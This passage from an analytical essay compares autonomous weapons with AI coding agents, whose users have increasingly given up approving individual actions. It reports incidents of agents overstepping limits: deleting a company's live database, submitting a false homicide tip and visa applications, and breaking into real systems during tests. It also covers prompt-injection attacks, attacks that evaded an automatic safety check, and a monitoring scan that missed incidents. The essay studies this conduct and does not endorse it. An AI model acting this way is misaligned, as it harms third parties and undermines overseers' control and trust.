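Bode and Watts also acknowledge that their catalogue relies on information from manufacturers, defence ministries and news reports. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers or play it down to avoid criticism, and few publish failed tests. A brochure may also list a capability that nobody has used. Bode and Huelss cite a 2016 strike in Nagorno-Karabakh in which an Azerbaijani Harop reportedly hit a bus and killed seven people. They note that the Harop can attack radars autonomously, but a bus doesn't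 normally transmit radar signals. An operator watching through the drone's camera probably chose the bus, in which case the strike is poor evidence that a machine selected the wrong target.

Many errors attributed to weapons began with people who failed to keep others out of the way, as in the losses of Jagvivek's crewman and Flight 1812. Other errors may have begun when someone misread a screen. Roff suggested, according to Popular Science, that whoever shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 may have mistaken it for a military transport. In that account, the missile's seeker also contributed, because it could find a large aircraft but was less good at distinguishing an airliner from a transport.

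Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020 is even harder to classify. Iranian officials said the operator of a Tor-M1 air defence system had mistaken it for a cruise missile. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach headquarters. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think the official explanation suggests manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. They still object to blaming human error alone, since the equipment and the short deadline shaped what the operator could do.

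That objection is fair, but if every human mistake near an automated system counts as evidence against automation, the thesis is hard to disprove. An investigator would have to establish what the crew saw, what the software recommended and whether more time would have changed the decision.

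## What the weapons record predicts for AI agents

AI coding agents usually show a permission prompt before they run a command or change a file. The user can then allow the action or stop it, much as the pilot of an early drone could continue or turn away. Many users have given up that choice within months. The companies that run the agents have detailed records of how this happened, which make it possible to test whether the pattern from weapons also holds for software.

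The weapons cases suggest four predictions:

| Prediction | Basis in the weapons cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval moves from single actions to whole tasks | Shrike crews chose one radar; Harpy crews choose an area and a type of radar | Experienced users keep approving each action |
| Speed and lost contact drive the change more than any decision to trust the machine | Patriot crews had seconds to act; jammers cut off drone pilots | People delegate only after tests show that the agent is reliable |
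| Official definitions adapt to what is already in use | The US opposed "meaningful human control" because many existing weapons would fail it | A new rule forces developers to change a widely used agent |
| Control returns mainly when an outside rule demands it | Rules of engagement led Britain to add a laser to Brimstone | Developers restore limits by themselves after a mistake |

The fourth has exceptions even among weapons. For instance, buyers of the Super aEgis II gun turret asked that it need an operator's approval to fire, though no rule required this.

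Most of the usage data come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The company can see what its users do, but it also has a commercial interest in having them give the agent longer tasks.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how supervision changes as users gain experience. The data come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

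Interruptions rose with experience too. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on the study, emphasizes that they intervene only slightly more often.

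The reasons for interrupting support the second reading. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of the agent's turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt). In the other turns, there may have been nothing to correct, or users may have missed the mistakes.

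Experience may also explain less of the change than it appears to. The study was published only five months after the sign-up date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

The longest turns grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. Half of all turns still lasted less than about 45 seconds, so most people weren't handing over large tasks.

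Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, so people are less involved in the tasks where the agent makes the most choices.

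Other sources provide less evidence. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, which fits the prediction. It also cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025) that doesn't fit, because it found that agents in regular commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. *AI Agent Autonomy* describes users moving from their code editors to workflows that an agent carries out. It comes from Jellyfish Research, part of a firm that sells software for measuring engineering teams.

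The change went much further in 2026. By June, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which a second program examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

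The first prediction therefore holds for programming. It is unclear whether it holds for other work, because software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, while a lawyer may need hours to check a contract written by an agent.

### How good was the approval that people gave up?

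Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. People evidently review an agent's proposals when doing so seems worth their time.

To test how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

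The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore help, but even fresh testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through.

Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and testers had rejected only six of those, so combining the two checks would have added almost nothing. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, based on their overall rejection rate of 13.6%. The commands the program missed seem to have been hard for people too, so the second check helped less than its own success rate suggests. The same was true of the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile.

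The testers were working in somebody else's test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A programmer with a live customer database might read the prompts more carefully. The experiment is good evidence that people approve prompts out of habit, but the 13.6% figure may be too low for people who have something to lose.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that an automated safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode has the higher rate of serious harm overall. Suppose the system flags one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because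 people give auto mode longer tasks. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish how often the system flags each kind of session.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between full access and automatic review. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack both companies' agents with malicious instructions hidden in material the agents read. Against one OpenAI model, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with automatic review. All 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. The comparison between the companies deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the test, but the gap between OpenAI's two settings suggests that an automatic check is much better than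 none.

### Why people stopped approving

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 because users who must approve every command and file change "can't kick off a large task and walk away", according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users of coding agents lose contact because they want to do something else, whereas an Exocet's pilot lost control of the missile because the target was beyond reach, and a drone pilot loses control because of a jammer.

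Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, whose colleagues hated the approval prompts but whose company considered it too dangerous to skip them all. Kai was building a tool to send sensitive requests to a person for review, but dropped it when auto mode came out. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," Kai said. Kai now usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary.

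A rough calculation shows why nobody could do that with approval prompts. If each session takes 200 actions and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, one session requires 50 minutes of approvals and four require more than three hours. In another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, so ordinary users would also spend a lot of time on approvals.

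Trust is the rival explanation. Anthropic's February study attributes the gradual rise in automatic approval partly to a "steady accumulation of trust". Anthropic's own staff had some reason to trust the agent, since its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The same users who approve nearly every command reject two plans in five, which suggests that trust in the agent's judgement isn't the main reason they approve commands. Effort explains the difference more easily, because one plan covers a whole task and takes a minute to read, while commands arrive by the dozen. The comparison isn't decisive, since some users may have rejected plans only because they preferred another approach.

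The order of events is better evidence, because users were already switching off the prompts before Anthropic offered them a tested replacement. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were heading towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic then made a deliberate decision to trust the new program after months of internal and outside tests, which would count against the prediction. But its alternative was to keep prompts that many people had stopped reading. The prediction therefore holds for the users but only partly for Anthropic, because the program could have failed the tests.

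Kai still reviews the agent's work personally when it affects other teams. Ukrainian pilots and RAF crews also kept a choice in some settings after giving it up in others. How much Kai delegates depends on who a mistake would hurt, and general trust in the agent wouldn't explain that.

### Standards that follow practice

The third prediction is harder to test because no government has yet written a widely applied definition of human oversight for AI agents. Companies have begun to argue about what that definition should contain. In February Anthropic advised policymakers not to require a person's approval for every action, saying such a requirement "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It argued that the focus should be on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, and cited what experienced users already did as support.

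American officials had made much the same argument against "meaningful human control" of weapons. In both cases, existing practice helped determine what counted as a reasonable rule. The evidence also partly supported Anthropic's advice. Its later experiment found that approving every action, at least as its testers did it, stopped few dangerous commands.

In its August announcement, Anthropic said it had tested whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a sensible test for a company deciding which default will do less harm, but it is a low standard for oversight because the product had already worn out those users' attention. A regulator could instead compare auto mode with a rested reviewer who sees only the few actions that can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers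 depend on.

The new default will also affect later evidence. In February, Claude Code still asked for approval unless the user changed the settings, so anyone who used automatic approval had chosen it. Since August, many people have had it without choosing it. If a future study finds automatic approval in 80% of sessions, that figure won't be a sound measure of trust, and a legislator who treats automatic approval as normal practice will be relying on a setting the company picked.

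The prediction will get a proper test when a legislature or regulator defines oversight for agents. If the definition accepts an automatic check as sufficient because most agents already work that way, the prediction is right. A rule requiring Anthropic or OpenAI to restore human approval for some class of actions would count against it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms and other rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

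The agent used an access token, a long password for software, to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains. Its founder wrote that the company would never have stored the token if anyone there had known it could also delete live data. Railway's system accepted the command without requiring confirmation. The backups were in the same storage volume as the live data, so the command deleted them too, and the newest copy the founder could find was three months old.

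The agent went beyond its task by deleting the live database without being told to. It could do so because people had earlier set limits without knowing what those limits allowed, much as a planner might draw a search area for a Harpy without knowing what is inside. *Empty Pockets*, a Daily WTF article, calls the poorly supervised agent only one ingredient in the disaster. The mistaken command would have failed if the agent had been using a token with narrower permissions.

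It isn't clear whether the agent asked for permission first. If it did, the prompt would have contained a long technical command in the middle of other work, and Anthropic's testers let most such commands through.

Railway recovered the data within about three days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). People who deleted something through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to those deletions and promised to reconsider what each token permits. Tom's Hardware had seen nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

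The 48-hour delay protects the data even if the user is asleep, as Fido's depth limit protected ships whether or not the aircrew had noticed them. It doesn't return any decision to a person at the moment of deletion. No government or court required the delay. Railway had an angry customer and a good deal of publicity, and it could fix the fault in days.

### Who restored the limits

Anthropic's mistakes in the summer of 2026 also test the fourth prediction. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests because people had misconfigured the test environments. Anthropic temporarily halted some training and tightened its procedures. The entry is dated 1 September, more than a month before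 the White House demanded any such measures.

On 18 July, in an unrelated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

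The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

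It made that public on 9 October, the same day the White House intervened. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, but officials processed none of them. The government's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said, though they named no penalties.

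Five days later, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The two companies and outside researchers were already looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* in September.

These outside demands concern disclosure and repair. None requires a person to approve an agent's actions, so even full compliance would restore little of the kind of control that Brimstone's laser gave RAF crews. Companies imposed the limits that did restrict agents, Railway within days and Anthropic within weeks of discovering its incidents. This is evidence against the fourth prediction. Anthropic could have acted first because it expected regulators to step in, which is plausible for the decision on internet access but harder to argue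 for the halt in training.

The restored limits also covered only part of what agents do. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July, and auto mode became the default for many customers 15 days later. These are compatible, because the break-ins happened in badly configured tests and auto mode adds a check that many customers had gone without. But a company can tighten control over its own experiments while its customers approve fewer and fewer of their agents' actions.

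### The broad version of the worry

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the concern from single tools to whole societies. It argues that incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile machine, because people would slowly lose influence over the systems they live under. AI would replace workers and then managers, and content made by AI would crowd out content made by people. Governments that no longer depended on people's work would have less reason to respond to them. According to the paper, these changes would follow from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and preventing them would take regulation, international coordination and new basic research.

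The coding data contain one small example of such an incentive. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. More productive programmers may have adopted it first. But a firm that believes the figure has a reason to stop approving individual actions, and a stronger one once its competitors have stopped. Although a user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, it is harder for a firm to go back if it has cut staff because it assumed nobody needs to review every step.

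In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the argument by Kulveit and colleagues as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. They do describe feedback between technology and institutions, but in Jedlička's reading it only makes the danger worse. They leave out organised opposition, conflict and people changing their minds in response to events. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it, so people act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it.

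The weapons record gives this reply some support, since the US turned down LOCAAS even though it worked. The events of October 2026 are also the kind of negative feedback Jedlička expects.

But that feedback followed events outsiders could see, such as a false police tip or an airliner falling into the sea. Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about losses that produce no such event. When a user approves the two-hundredth prompt without reading it and the command is harmless, nobody protests and there is nothing to investigate. So the reply is convincing about visible harms, but much less so about habits like this one.

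Jedlička predicts that AI development may branch, reverse or stop suddenly, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious social upheaval. The paper uses historical comparisons as guides to recurring patterns, without implying that AI will repeat any of them. Comparisons between AI agents and torpedoes or missiles need the same caution.

### Where the comparison fails

Agents are in one respect harder to limit than homing weapons. A homing weapon does one thing, so its designers know what harm to guard against, but an agent with a browser can do almost anything a web page permits, and nobody can list all of that in advance. The instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 listed five kinds of forbidden action but omitted the one that mattered.

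Agents, however, can stop and ask for clarification, whereas a missile without a data link cannot consult its crew when it finds two ships where they expected one. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. An agent may still fail to ask when it should, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted the database without checking with anyone.

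Unlike an explosion, many of an agent's actions can also be undone. Anthropic's researchers judged that only 0.8% of the actions in their sample, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. That is one in 125, and a long task may involve hundreds of actions. Whether an action can be undone also depends on who built the system that carries it out. At Railway, a deletion made through the website could be undone, but the same deletion made through software could not, until the company changed this. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a television programme's finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

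Another difference is that weapons often leave poor evidence of what went wrong, while an AI company can keep a transcript of everything its agent did. Somebody still has to search the transcripts, and in its assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic says it scanned roughly 141,000, so many that it used an AI agent to search them. The scan missed a set of tests in which the models had internet access. Staff found these tests only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, and discovered that they included a fourth break-in, from January.

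Each company also sees only its own part of the record. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably tell which requests from another company's agent belong to the same task. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, an investigator might need records from the user, the coding tool's maker, the model's developer and the hosting company.

Finally, a company can change software overnight. Harpoon crews waited forty years for a data link, while Railway fixed its deletion command within days. When the safety firm Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the program, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This speed should make mistakes much easier to correct with agents than with missiles, but it also makes limits easier to relax. An air force must rewrite its orders and retrain its crews to widen a missile's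 use, whereas one software update can change the default for every customer who has never opened the settings.
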